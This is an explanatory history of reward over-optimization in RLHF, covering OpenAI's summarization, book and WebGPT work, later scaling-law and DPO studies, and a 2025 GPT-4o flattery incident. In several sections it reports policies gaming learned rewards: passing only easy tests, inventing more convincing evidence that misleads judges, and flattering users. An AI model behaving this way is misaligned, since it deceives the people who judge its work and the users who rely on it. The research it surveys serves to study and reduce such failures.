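Best-of-N can over-optimize. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the quality of ordinary summaries follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the reward model scores them perfectly. But one summary in 1,000 has a strange feature that lowers its quality to −3, and the reward model scores it about 5.

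| N | Divergence | Chance of picking a strange summary | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 nats | 0.8% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 3.2 nats | 6% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 512 | 5.2 nats | 40% | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| 2,048 | 6.6 nats | 87% | 4.8 | −2.2 |

Choosing from more summaries mostly finds better ones at first, but eventually it mostly finds ones that the reward model overrates. The score rises with each row, while quality peaks and then falls, as it did in OpenAI's experiment. The reward model is wrong about one summary in 1,000 in every row, and only the number of summaries to choose from changes.

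The team used best-of-N to compare their reward models with ROUGE, the word-overlap score. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the measures' different units don't matter. The 1.3B supervised model wrote all the candidates, and only the rule for choosing among them changed.

Choosing summaries by ROUGE stopped improving their quality sooner than choosing by any of the three reward models tested, and its best result was substantially worse. ROUGE did worse even though it compares each candidate with the human-written reference, which the reward models did not use when scoring. Word overlap with a good summary is evidently a poor measure of a summary's quality.

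ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. Given two summaries from a supervised model, labelers preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57 percent of the time. For two summaries from the 6.7B feedback model, this fell to 50 percent, no better than chance. The 6.7B reward model still agreed with labelers on 62 percent of the same comparisons. So a learned reward was a better target than the standard automatic score, even though policies could over-optimize both.

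Comparing best-of-N with PPO also showed that divergence is an imperfect measure of over-optimization, because the same number of nats can correspond to different degrees of it in the two methods. When a best-of-N system and a PPO policy had the same average reward, labelers rated their summaries about equally, but the PPO policy had diverged further from the starting model.

### How the final models differed

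The final models moved much less far from their starting models than the policy that wrote "pls halp". The 6.7B policy ended 14 nats away, and the 1.3B policy, which OpenAI released, ended 18 nats away. Labelers gave the 6.7B policy's summaries a perfect 7 for overall quality 45 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the reference summaries and 20 percent for the supervised model of the same size.

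The 6.7B reward model agreed with labelers 62 percent of the time on summaries from the policy trained against it. This is the best evidence that the policy had not been optimized too far, since agreement would have been below 50 percent if the scores had become anti-correlated with preference. Agreement was higher, at 70 percent, on summaries from the 6.7B supervised model, and the difference could be an early sign of over-optimization. But labelers also agreed with each other less on the policy's summaries, 60 percent of the time compared with 71 percent for the supervised model's, so the policy's summaries may simply have been closer in quality and harder to compare.

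A milder length preference remained. When the 6.7B reward model compared two summaries from the final policy, it scored the longer one higher 60 percent of the time, while labelers preferred the longer one 56 percent of the time.

In the paper's main set of Reddit examples, both final policies also ended all three of their summaries with a question, such as "What can I do to redeem myself?" All three posts asked for advice, so the questions may reflect the posts rather than the preference for a closing question. Summaries of embarrassing stories would have been a better check, because a closing question would be out of place in them.

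The final reward models had an advantage over rm3 because their training data included labelers' judgments of summaries from the three listed test policies. About 12,000 of the roughly 65,000 final comparisons included at least one of these summaries. The test policies had moved up to 19 nats from their starting model, about as far as the final policies would, so the final reward models could learn what people thought of text at that distance. Ziegler and colleagues had proposed this batch method in 2019. With it, labelers could correct a reward model's mistakes before the next policy exploited them further.

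The listed training data includes no summaries from the policy at 250 nats, though, and the paper doesn't report repeating the PPO test with the final reward models. A policy trained against those models with a much lower β might have learned a different template that scored just as well.

Later readers sometimes treated the extreme summaries as evidence about RLHF in general. *Mysteries of mode collapse* originally blamed RLHF for the repetitive answers of text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI offered to customers. The essay was corrected after its author learned that OpenAI had probably not used RLHF on that model, but it still cited the 2020 summaries and a second-hand story about another OpenAI model as signs that RLHF can cause the same problem. The summaries do show that it can if developers let a policy drift far enough, but they are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF models, because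 OpenAI's researchers deliberately trained the policy that produced them far past the normal stopping point.

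## 2021: what later experiments kept, and how alignment researchers read the failures

In 2021 OpenAI published two more projects that trained language models on human judgments, one to summarize whole books and the other to answer questions using a web browser. Both used GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the GPT-2 model used in the 2019 experiments. Both teams paid trained labelers by the hour, started from models that had already learned from human examples, and penalized the policy for drifting from those models.

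The new tasks were also harder to judge. A labeler can read a Reddit post in a minute or two, but a novel takes many hours, and checking an answer about science may require knowledge the labeler doesn't have.

### Judging a book in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it. They estimated that labelers could have read and summarized at most 2,000 books in the time they needed for about 100,000 short tasks. Six of the paper's seven authors had also worked on the 2020 summaries.

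The team therefore had a program divide each book into short passages, and the policy summarized each one. The program then joined neighboring summaries, and the policy summarized the combined text. They repeated these two steps until one summary covered the whole book.

| Level | What the policy summarized | Longest summary allowed | Typical number per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | 200 |
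| Group of passages | 10 to 13 passage summaries | 192 tokens | 20 |
| Larger section | Up to 8 group summaries | 384 tokens | A few |
| Whole book | The section summaries | 384 tokens | 1 |

The policy's input also included earlier summaries from the same level, which provided context on the story so far. Labelers usually compared three summaries of the same passage, which brought the time per comparison down to about 1.8 minutes, including reading. Writing a summary of a passage took 6.5 minutes.

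With this method, people could judge summaries at every level without reading the book. But they judged each summary only against the text it was made from. If a passage summary named the wrong character, a labeler one level up had to treat the wrong name as correct. Wu and colleagues would have liked to let labelers consult the original text, but their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the change would have complicated both the software and the labelers' job.

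Some errors were hard to catch even at the lowest level. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter shows that the request is for a dance. The policy saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal, and a labeler who saw only the same passage might well have accepted the summary.

For the final evaluation, two labelers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15 percent a 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than the human ones. Whole-book summaries scored well below the summaries at any single level. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors building up from one level to the next. Labelers judging the upper levels could not see errors from below,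 because those errors were already part of the text they were given.

Readers most often complained that the model confused characters and credited them with each other's actions. It sometimes gave the protagonist the author's name. It also missed the main point of many books. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president.

In a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's work, a commenter called its summary of *Frankenstein* "extremely accurate" but complained that it missed the moral about an overeager scientist meddling with powers he can't control. The summary begins with Mary Shelley, the novel's author, rescuing a stranger from a sledge, but in the book the explorer Robert Walton rescues him. The commenter knew the story well enough to explain its moral, but either overlooked this mistake or didn't mind it.

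### Starting again each round

To counter labelers' preference for longer summaries, the book team told them to imagine that a 100-token summary had a budget of 100 tokens and a 200-token summary had a budget of 200, and to pick the one that used its budget better. The team reported that length then had no significant effect on the ratings. In 2020, OpenAI had needed to correct for length statistically after collecting the ratings.

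As in 2020, the team collected labels in batches and retrained the reward model between batches, usually on all the labels so far. They also tried updating the previous reward model with only the new labels, which took less computing power, but couldn't tell whether the result was better or worse.

They considered a similar shortcut for the policy, starting each round from the previous round's policy and using the KL penalty to measure drift from there. But they noticed that reinforcement learning was making the summaries less varied. At one point, the policy strongly favored summaries that began "[X] reflects". They decided instead to start every round from the latest supervised model and measure drift from that model.

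The formula for the optimal policy shows why this matters. If the first round starts from ρ and uses the reward r₁, perfect training gives

π₁ ∝ ρ · exp(r₁/β)

If the second round starts from π₁ and penalizes drift only from π₁, the result is

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r₂/β) = ρ · exp((r₁ + r₂)/β)

When the reward models mostly agree, two rounds of this are like training once from ρ with β halved, and five rounds are like dividing β by five. Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 had made the divergence five times as large in the 2020 test, so a policy could drift a long way even if each round seemed to change it only a little. Starting again from ρ instead gives ρ · exp(r₂/β), so the newest reward model replaces the old one rather than adding to it. Real training stops short of the optimum, but the drift would accumulate in the same way.

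Wu and colleagues didn't explain why the policy settled on "reflects". Labelers had instructions to favor larger themes over lists of events, and a sentence about what a character reflects on sounds like a theme. A reward model could have learned to reward the wording along with the quality it usually signals.

The team published no test of over-optimization like the one in 2020. They generally chose β (0.02 in most runs) by aiming for an amount of drift that seemed reasonable. Their last 175-billion-parameter policy, trained with additional labels from all levels, was worse than the previous one at every level. The reward model was still about as accurate on the lower levels, so they suspected the reinforcement learning stage, but they couldn't rule out a bug, random variation between runs, or a reward model that had become easier to exploit. They noticed the problem in labelers' ratings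 before the final evaluation and used the earlier policy for their other results.

### Sixty-four answers

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and save quotations, and it then wrote an answer based on those quotations. Most questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The team first trained the model to imitate people who had used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers and used roughly 16,000 of them to train the final reward models.

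The researchers optimized against the reward model with PPO and with best-of-N, and labelers compared each result with the imitation model. The table's third column shows the win rates converted into points of reward, using the rule that turns score gaps into predicted choices. The divergence for best-of-64 is the same as in 2020 because it depends only on N.

| Method, 175B model | Preferred to imitation model | Gain in reward points | Divergence |
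|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 58% | 0.32 | About 12 nats |
| Best of 64 answers | 68% | 0.75 | 3.2 nats |

Reinforcement learning moved the model almost four times as far as best-of-64 did but improved it less than half as much. Combining the two was hardly better than best-of-64 alone, so Nakano and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their main models.

The WebGPT paper suggested over-optimization as one possible reason that PPO helped less than best-of-N. Most of the reward model's training data came from the imitation model and from best-of-N, so it may have been harder for best-of-N to exploit than for PPO. But best-of-64 also had an advantage unrelated to over-optimization, because each attempt could visit different websites and the reward model selected an answer after all the attempts had gathered their information. Reinforcement learning also depends on settings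 that are hard to get right. No experiment in the paper separates these explanations. Training a reward model equally on answers from PPO policies would have been a useful test.

Much of the original gap between the reinforcement learning model and the imitation baseline disappeared when the team adjusted how long the baseline trained and how randomly it sampled.

Nakano and colleagues were more cautious about drift than the 2020 team. They set limits on divergence and stopped training early, at about 7 to 12 nats depending on the size of the model, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the final summarizers of 2020. For the largest model, they had people judge policies stopped at different limits. They also trained a second reward model on separate comparisons. The first reward model picked the best of N answers, and the second scored the one it picked:

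predicted quality = average of r₂(the answer with the highest r₁ out of N)

If the first model overrates an answer because of some accident in its training data, the second often won't. The team sampled one large pool of answers and sorted it by r₁, instead of sampling N new answers for every estimate. They then weighted each answer's r₂ score by how often that answer would have the highest r₁ score in a random group of N. In a pool of four with groups of two, the lowest-ranked answer never has the highest score, and the others, in ascending order, have it in 1, 2 and 3 of the 6 possible groups, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

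This predicted labelers' preferences well for N up to 64. The team expected it to become too optimistic for much larger N, once the chosen answers began to exploit mistakes that both reward models shared. They endorsed the second model only for answers that didn't come from reinforcement learning, which suggests that PPO could already exploit some shared mistakes.

### Sources that convince labelers

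Labelers for *WebGPT* judged whether each claim in an answer was common knowledge or was supported by a reliable source among the quotations. They didn't have to find out whether the answer was true, because Nakano and colleagues thought independent research would be too difficult and subjective. Checking a claim against a quotation is easier and gives people less to disagree about.

In 2019, some labelers may have checked summaries by looking for the same words in the source. The web team had its labelers do a much more careful version of this check. They also rated how trustworthy the sources were, and each comparison took about 10 minutes. Labelers agreed with researchers 74 percent of the time and with each other 73 percent of the time. In a survey, the team asked labelers whether they had come up with any shortcuts.

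The answers could still follow their sources closely. The paper's one randomly chosen example, about why some words are "bad", follows a radio station's web page almost clause by clause. But a human demonstrator's answer to the same question also copied whole clauses from its sources, so the model may have learned this from the demonstrations rather than the reward.

Both 2021 teams also collected more detailed feedback than a choice between outputs, as Ziegler and colleagues had suggested. In the book project, labelers highlighted the mistakes in summaries, and in the web project they marked how well the sources supported each claim. Training on this feedback did not improve either team's reward model, though the book team had done only exploratory tests. Marking claims may still have helped labelers make better choices.

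Labelers saw only the quotations the model had saved, so training rewarded the model for picking sources that would convince them, even when those sources misrepresented the evidence as a whole. This was the main worry for Nakano and colleagues, who expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and with harder or more subjective questions. They proposed debate as a remedy, with models trained to find evidence for and against a claim.

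They saw "early signs" of the problem when the model accepted a question's assumptions. Asked whether someone who dreams of something and makes a wish will succeed, it answered that wishes can come true "by the power of thought". The team also wrote skeptical, neutral and affirming questions about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, including the affirming question "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" Affirming questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, but the sample was too small to be sure. All the models refuted the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the phrasing had no clear effect on this.

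This is weak evidence for the worry. Every model in the test used best-of-N, so the results don't show whether the imitation model, which had never been optimized for labelers' approval, would have done the same. A search phrased like the question could also turn up pages that share its assumptions. The design of the training creates an incentive to choose convincing sources, but the experiment doesn't show that this incentive had changed the model's behavior.

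To address an older concern that the same labelers supplied both the training data and the final verdict, Nakano and colleagues hired new people to compare the model's answers with the top-voted answers on Reddit. They gave these judges short instructions and removed the references. The judges preferred the model's answers 69 percent of the time. Yet the team put more trust in another comparison, in which labelers following the training procedure preferred the model's answers to the human demonstrators' 56 percent of the time. One reason was that the new judges, without references, were less able to tell whether an answer was true.

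### A failed attempt with music

Outside OpenAI, Gwern tried the released 2019 code on poetry and folk music between November 2019 and January 2020, and described the results in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*. The model was a small GPT-2 trained on tunes in ABC notation, which writes melodies as text. For each comparison, Gwern listened to two tunes for about 10 seconds each and picked the better one. Gwern made about 7,400 comparisons over 23 rounds, which took more than 40 hours.

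At first the music model couldn't learn. OpenAI's code gave a fixed score of −1 to any output without a period in the expected place, because the company's labelers were judging English text meant to stop at the end of a sentence. Tunes in ABC notation rarely contain periods, so almost every tune got the same score. Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned this rule in their paper, but Gwern understood its effect only after rereading the paper. As with the sign error, the code gave the policy the wrong reward regardless of what the labeler preferred.

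Gwern also found the KL penalty too strict for music and raised the target from 6 nats to 25. The policy then kept collapsing into tunes that repeated a note or short phrase. Gwern marked these as losers and tried again, but a run could take a day and usually ended in a single new bad tune. After Gwern restored the stricter penalty, training stayed stable for a long time, then suddenly collapsed.

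The task made this kind of collapse easy because Gwern's policy started every tune from the same two tokens and, unlike a summarizer, had no source text to match. One overrated tune could therefore earn the top score every time.

Gwern stopped the last run before it was likely to collapse, then compared the trained model's tunes with the original model's in a blind test. The trained model won 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44 percent, and chance could explain the difference from half.

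Gwern thought the most likely reason was too few ratings, since OpenAI had used 60,000 for summaries. The comparisons may also have been less informative than OpenAI's, because they paired unrelated tunes instead of different continuations of the same opening. A script had also rejected broken or repetitive tunes, and these rejections supplied about 70 percent of the training comparisons. Gwern suspected this had taught the reward model to recognize faulty notation instead of good music.

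The poetry experiment ended after a few rounds. Each poem had different flaws, and Gwern doubted that a reward model could learn to detect them from simple comparisons.

### Visible failures and hidden ones

One view at the time was that the early failures called for better labels and more restraint in optimizing learned rewards. The 2020 draft for Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter made a point about data quality and added that developers can't optimize a learned reward without limit, even with very large models. The newsletter covered the paper in *AN #116 How to make explanations of neurons compositional*.

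Much of the 2021 work supports this view. The book team reduced the length preference by changing the instructions and avoided repetitive openings by restarting from the supervised model. Gwern's experience with music suggests that the remedies can take more effort. The tunes were audibly bad, but neither Gwern's own labels nor a strict penalty was enough to make the method work. However, Gwern used a small model and few ratings.

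Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's paper thought the advice about labels was right but old, because people who worked with labeled data already knew that it helped to train labelers well and give them clear instructions, but most couldn't afford to. The commenter also distinguished whether a reward model captures people's preferences from whether reinforcement learning is a good way to use it, two questions that OpenAI's results had combined. The distinction seems to have mattered in *WebGPT*, where the same reward model was much more useful for choosing among answers than for training the policy.

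The commenter also wanted to know how well a model would do if it only imitated good examples from the same labelers. Wu and colleagues tested this on book passages with a 6-billion-parameter model. Training on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as imitating 10,000 written summaries. Training on 10,000 of each clearly beat imitating 20,000 summaries, and labelers could make a comparison in about a third of the time it took to write a summary. So the benefit of feedback didn't come only from having better labelers.

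The other view was that the early failures were examples of a problem that would get harder to notice as tasks became harder to judge. The 2021 researchers held this view, and it was why they undertook the book project. Wu and colleagues wrote that people would need ways to give feedback on tasks they could hardly evaluate, and they considered this a critical part of making AI systems act on human values. They argued that automatic measures were no substitute because optimizing them can have unintended consequences, citing Victoria Krakovna's 2020 work on systems that exploit badly specified goals. In their warning about convincing sources, Nakano and colleagues applied the same concern to a model that could choose what its judges saw.

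People can hold both views, and Paul Christiano and several co-authors worked on the 2019 and 2020 experiments as well as the book project. More labels can correct a fault that labelers recognize, but if labelers mistake the fault for a strength, more labels of the same kind will reinforce it.

The copying in 2019 was already an example of the second problem, because labelers approved of it. The researchers noticed it because they could read a short post and its summary and disagree with the labelers. To find the mistakes in the book summaries, however, someone had to spend 12 hours reading the book.

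## 2022–2026: the early lessons measured and tested again

OpenAI applied its summarization method to general use with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow customers' written instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote that their method followed the 2019 and 2020 experiments. They again started from a supervised model, worked closely with their labelers, about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, and kept the KL penalty to limit over-optimization.

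Labelers now ranked four to nine outputs at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so comparisons accumulated quickly. The reward model overfit when the team shuffled all the pairs together, and they solved this by training it on all of a prompt's pairs at once.

The team also checked whether the policy had learned only the particular tastes of its own labelers. People who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did. Reward models trained on four groups of labelers predicted a fifth group's choices 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they were trained on. The preferences therefore carried over to new people, although mistakes that most people make would also carry over.

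### How much optimization a reward model can take

In the 2020 over-optimization test, every point on the curve required new human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated this "gold" model's score as the true reward. The gold model compared pairs of outputs, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They could then optimize against a small reward model and check the results with the gold one as often as they liked.

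Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, in nats, and let R be the gold reward, with the starting model at 0. The two methods of optimization followed different curves:

best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The constant a sets how quickly the text improves at the start, and b sets how strongly over-optimization reduces that improvement. Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The second formula fails very close to the starting model, where its slope becomes infinite.

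Best-of-N peaks at d = a/(2b), and reinforcement learning at d = exp(a/b − 1). The table uses invented constants, with b = 0.25 for both methods, a = 1 for best-of-N, and a = 0.6 for reinforcement learning.

| Divergence | d | Samples needed for best-of-N | Gold reward, best-of-N | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 1 | About 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 nats | 2 | About 150 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
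| 9 nats | 3 | About 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 16 nats | 4 | About 24 million | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| 64 nats | 8 | Out of reach | – | 0.64 |
| 256 nats | 16 | Out of reach | – | −1.49 |

In this example, best-of-N does best at a divergence of 4 nats and has lost all its gains by 16. Reinforcement learning needs more divergence both to improve the text and to degrade it. Gao and colleagues found the same difference in their experiments. As in 2020, the two methods looked much more alike at equal reward-model scores than at equal divergence.

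The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then found that it predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more labels both moved the turning point, a question the 2020 curve had left open. As reward models grew, b fell smoothly, while a stayed the same for reinforcement learning. In the example, lowering b from 0.25 to 0.20 would move the peak from 16 nats to 55 and raise its height from 1.01 to 1.48. More comparisons also helped, but only once there were about 2,000 of them. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't.

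The researchers compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. The larger policy therefore did not over-optimize sooner, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### Why the curve turns down

Random noise in a reward model can't explain the decline. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, half a point of quality and half a point of noise, so the policy improves less than its score but never gets worse.

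Gao and colleagues thought the decline came mostly from text unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit. A policy can then write answers so long that the pattern no longer holds. OpenAI had seen this in other InstructGPT experiments, where policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

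This explanation supports collecting labels in rounds, as OpenAI had done since 2020. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of k rounds that together cover a distance d:

R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

In the example, a single run to 64 nats gives a reward of 0.64. Two rounds that each cover half the distance would give 2.03, twice the reward for a single run to 16 nats. The researchers did not test this prediction, which assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that distances add up from one round to the next.

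### The KL penalty as early stopping

The KL penalty did less than the 2019 and 2020 papers might suggest. When Gao and colleagues varied it, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model. A penalty made the policy settle closer to that model, but stopping training at the same divergence without a penalty produced an equally good policy. The penalty also raised the policy's score on the small reward model at a given divergence without raising the gold reward, which made the score more misleading. The team therefore used no penalty in their other experiments.

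They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. PPO also limits how much a policy can change in each step, which slows its drift even without a KL penalty. Still, the finding is compatible with the nonsense that OpenAI's policy wrote without a penalty in 2019. A policy seems to need something that stops it before it drifts too far, and the 2019 policy had nothing besides the penalty to do this.

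In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that a penalty can fail even when it keeps the policy very close to the starting model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The penalty fails this way only if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but not extremely rare.

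Suppose a policy writes ordinary text most of the time, but once in 1,000 outputs it writes something that the reward model scores at 1,000 or more. This adds at least about a point to its average score. The cost in divergence depends on how often the starting model would have written such text:

| Chance that the starting model's output scores above t | Divergence needed for the extra point |
|---|---|
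| 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) | About 0.013 nats |
| exp(−t) (light-tailed) | About 0.99 nats |

With heavy tails, the policy can raise its average score with even less divergence from the starting model by producing rarer outputs with still higher scores. Its average score can therefore grow without limit while its divergence shrinks toward zero. Nearly all its outputs remain ordinary, so on average its text is no better than the starting model's. This failure would look quite different from the one in 2020, when the policy drifted very far from the starting model and wrote garbled summaries.

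Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy-tailed errors in real reward models. They examined two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for sequences that the larger model would overrate. A policy that wrote the best of these 1 percent of the time would have moved more than 13 nats from its starting point and raised its average reward by only a few hundredths of a point.

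The paper also proves that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, weakening the penalty keeps improving the text. OpenAI's 2020 summaries and Gao's policies got worse instead, so at least one of those conditions must have failed. According to the paper, errors and quality are probably related in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes its largest errors on answers made worse by their length.

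### How far the data can take a policy

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models and left one practical question mostly unanswered. Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons helped, but found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, a policy chooses among possible responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It learns about them from M comparisons and may move at most K nats from the starting model. Its average improvement can't exceed

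σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that would be suitable for a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to choose any better.

Because of the logarithm, extra labels help much less than one might expect. If p is 1, the most generous case, the 5,000 labels that Ziegler and colleagues used for style tasks would support at most 9.2 nats of useful divergence, and the 60,000 they used for summaries would support at most 11.7. Twelve times as many labels raise the limit on improvement by only about 13 percent. This may partly explain why 20,000 labels worked no better than 5,000 on the style tasks, though a theoretical limit can't establish how a particular policy fell short of it.

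To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 setup with newer models. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The square root of log M described the improvement better than the alternatives they tried, and accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation. But they optimized with best-of-N and by reweighting outputs according to their scores. PPO usually needs more divergence for the same improvement, so a developer can't use these numbers directly to decide when to stop a PPO run.

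### Over-optimization without a reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's choices. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), reverses the formula for the optimal policy, π ∝ ρ · exp(r/β). If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must be

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for any two outputs to the same prompt, so it cancels when their rewards are compared. DPO puts this implied reward into the usual formula for predicting which output is preferred and adjusts the policy until the formula predicts the choices well.

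In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe DPO as more susceptible to over-optimization than reinforcement learning, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They cite earlier experiments in which both kinds of method got worse as the policy moved away from the starting model, with a larger decline for methods like DPO.

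Their explanation is that DPO usually learns from a fixed set of outputs written before training. Suppose the policy gives a preferred answer and a rejected one a 10 percent chance each. Training can reduce the loss by lowering the preferred answer to 5 percent and the rejected one to 1 percent, because the preferred answer is then five times as likely. The 14 percentage points they lose go to other answers, possibly ones that nobody has judged. The loss discourages drift only on the outputs in the dataset, which resemble the policy's own outputs less and less.

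Some evidence of this comes from OpenAI's summarization data. When Hugging Face trained DPO models on the 2020 comparisons, the implied reward generally fell for preferred summaries as well as rejected ones. That reward depends on how likely the model is to write a summary, so the models were becoming less likely to write even the summaries that labelers had preferred.

Nguyen and colleagues proposed weighting each comparison by how likely the current policy would be to write its two outputs, and capping extreme weights. They report that this reduced over-optimization, especially with weak regularization. Developers can also have people or a reward model judge new outputs as the policy changes. This works better than using old data, but it costs much more and brings back the complications that OpenAI struggled with in 2019.

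### Wrong answers that people accept

In an experiment with a gold reward model, that model's scores are correct by definition, so the experiment can't measure what happens when people prefer the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues considered this the main limitation of their work.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks whose answers they could check independently. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one built from judgments of similar arguments and the other from ordinary users' preferences between chatbots. In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs.

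The team then asked 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The team paid the judges more for correct judgments and didn't tell them whether an output came from before or after training. The last two columns of the table show how often people accepted an output as correct when both versions of the model had got the problem wrong.

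| Task | Rise in approval, in points | Judges' errors before | Judges' errors after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from chatbot users | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made people approve of the outputs more often, but the outputs were barely more correct. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more convincing. One answer quoted made-up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and a judge cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also contradicted itself less often, which removed one of the easiest ways to spot a wrong answer.

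The judges worked diligently, using the full three minutes on questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds compared with 540). Between 71 and 90 percent of them, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes when judging the trained model. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to train models to be correct, the models' wrong outputs fooled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

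The programming result supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests, because the reward used no human judgments. In a pilot study, the researchers noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests, and the judges then relied on simple tests too. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so judges had to rely on tests even more.

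This closely resembles the shortcut OpenAI suspected its labelers of taking in 2019, when some may have checked summaries only for copied text. Here the researchers knew which shortcut the judges used and could show that training on it raised approval without improving the programs. They did not show that either model intended to mislead anyone, and a model could learn all this behavior just from which outputs scored well. The models were small and the time limits short, so the error rates may differ considerably for today's models and for people with more time.

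OpenAI had a similar problem with a product in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. In an account published that May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users can prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

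The usual tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. In 2019, the researchers had likewise disliked summaries that their labelers preferred.

OpenAI's account can't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings, because it is an early diagnosis rather than an experiment and the update changed several things at once. Still, the company clearly found higher approval in its tests and then decided that the model was worse. Unlike the judges in the 2024 experiment, users recognized the fault within days, perhaps because flattery is easier to notice than a wrong answer about a long passage.

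### Rebuilding the original experiments

OpenAI released code for both its 2019 and 2020 experiments, and outside researchers have rebuilt them. Hugging Face rebuilt the style tasks in 2023 and found that small programming details could change how far a policy drifted. OpenAI's policy sampled text at a reduced temperature, which makes likely words even likelier. The code has to make the same adjustment when it calculates probabilities, or the KL penalty will apply to a different distribution from the one the text is sampled from. In an informal test without this adjustment, the divergence rose too fast and performance got worse. Like the sign error, this mistake could spoil the policy's training even if the labels and the reward model were good.

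In 2024, a team led by Hugging Face published a second reproduction, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, this time of OpenAI's 2020 summarization work. The team trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using OpenAI's published comparisons, and repeated the training with four random seeds. As in OpenAI's work, larger models did better. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy above the human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time.

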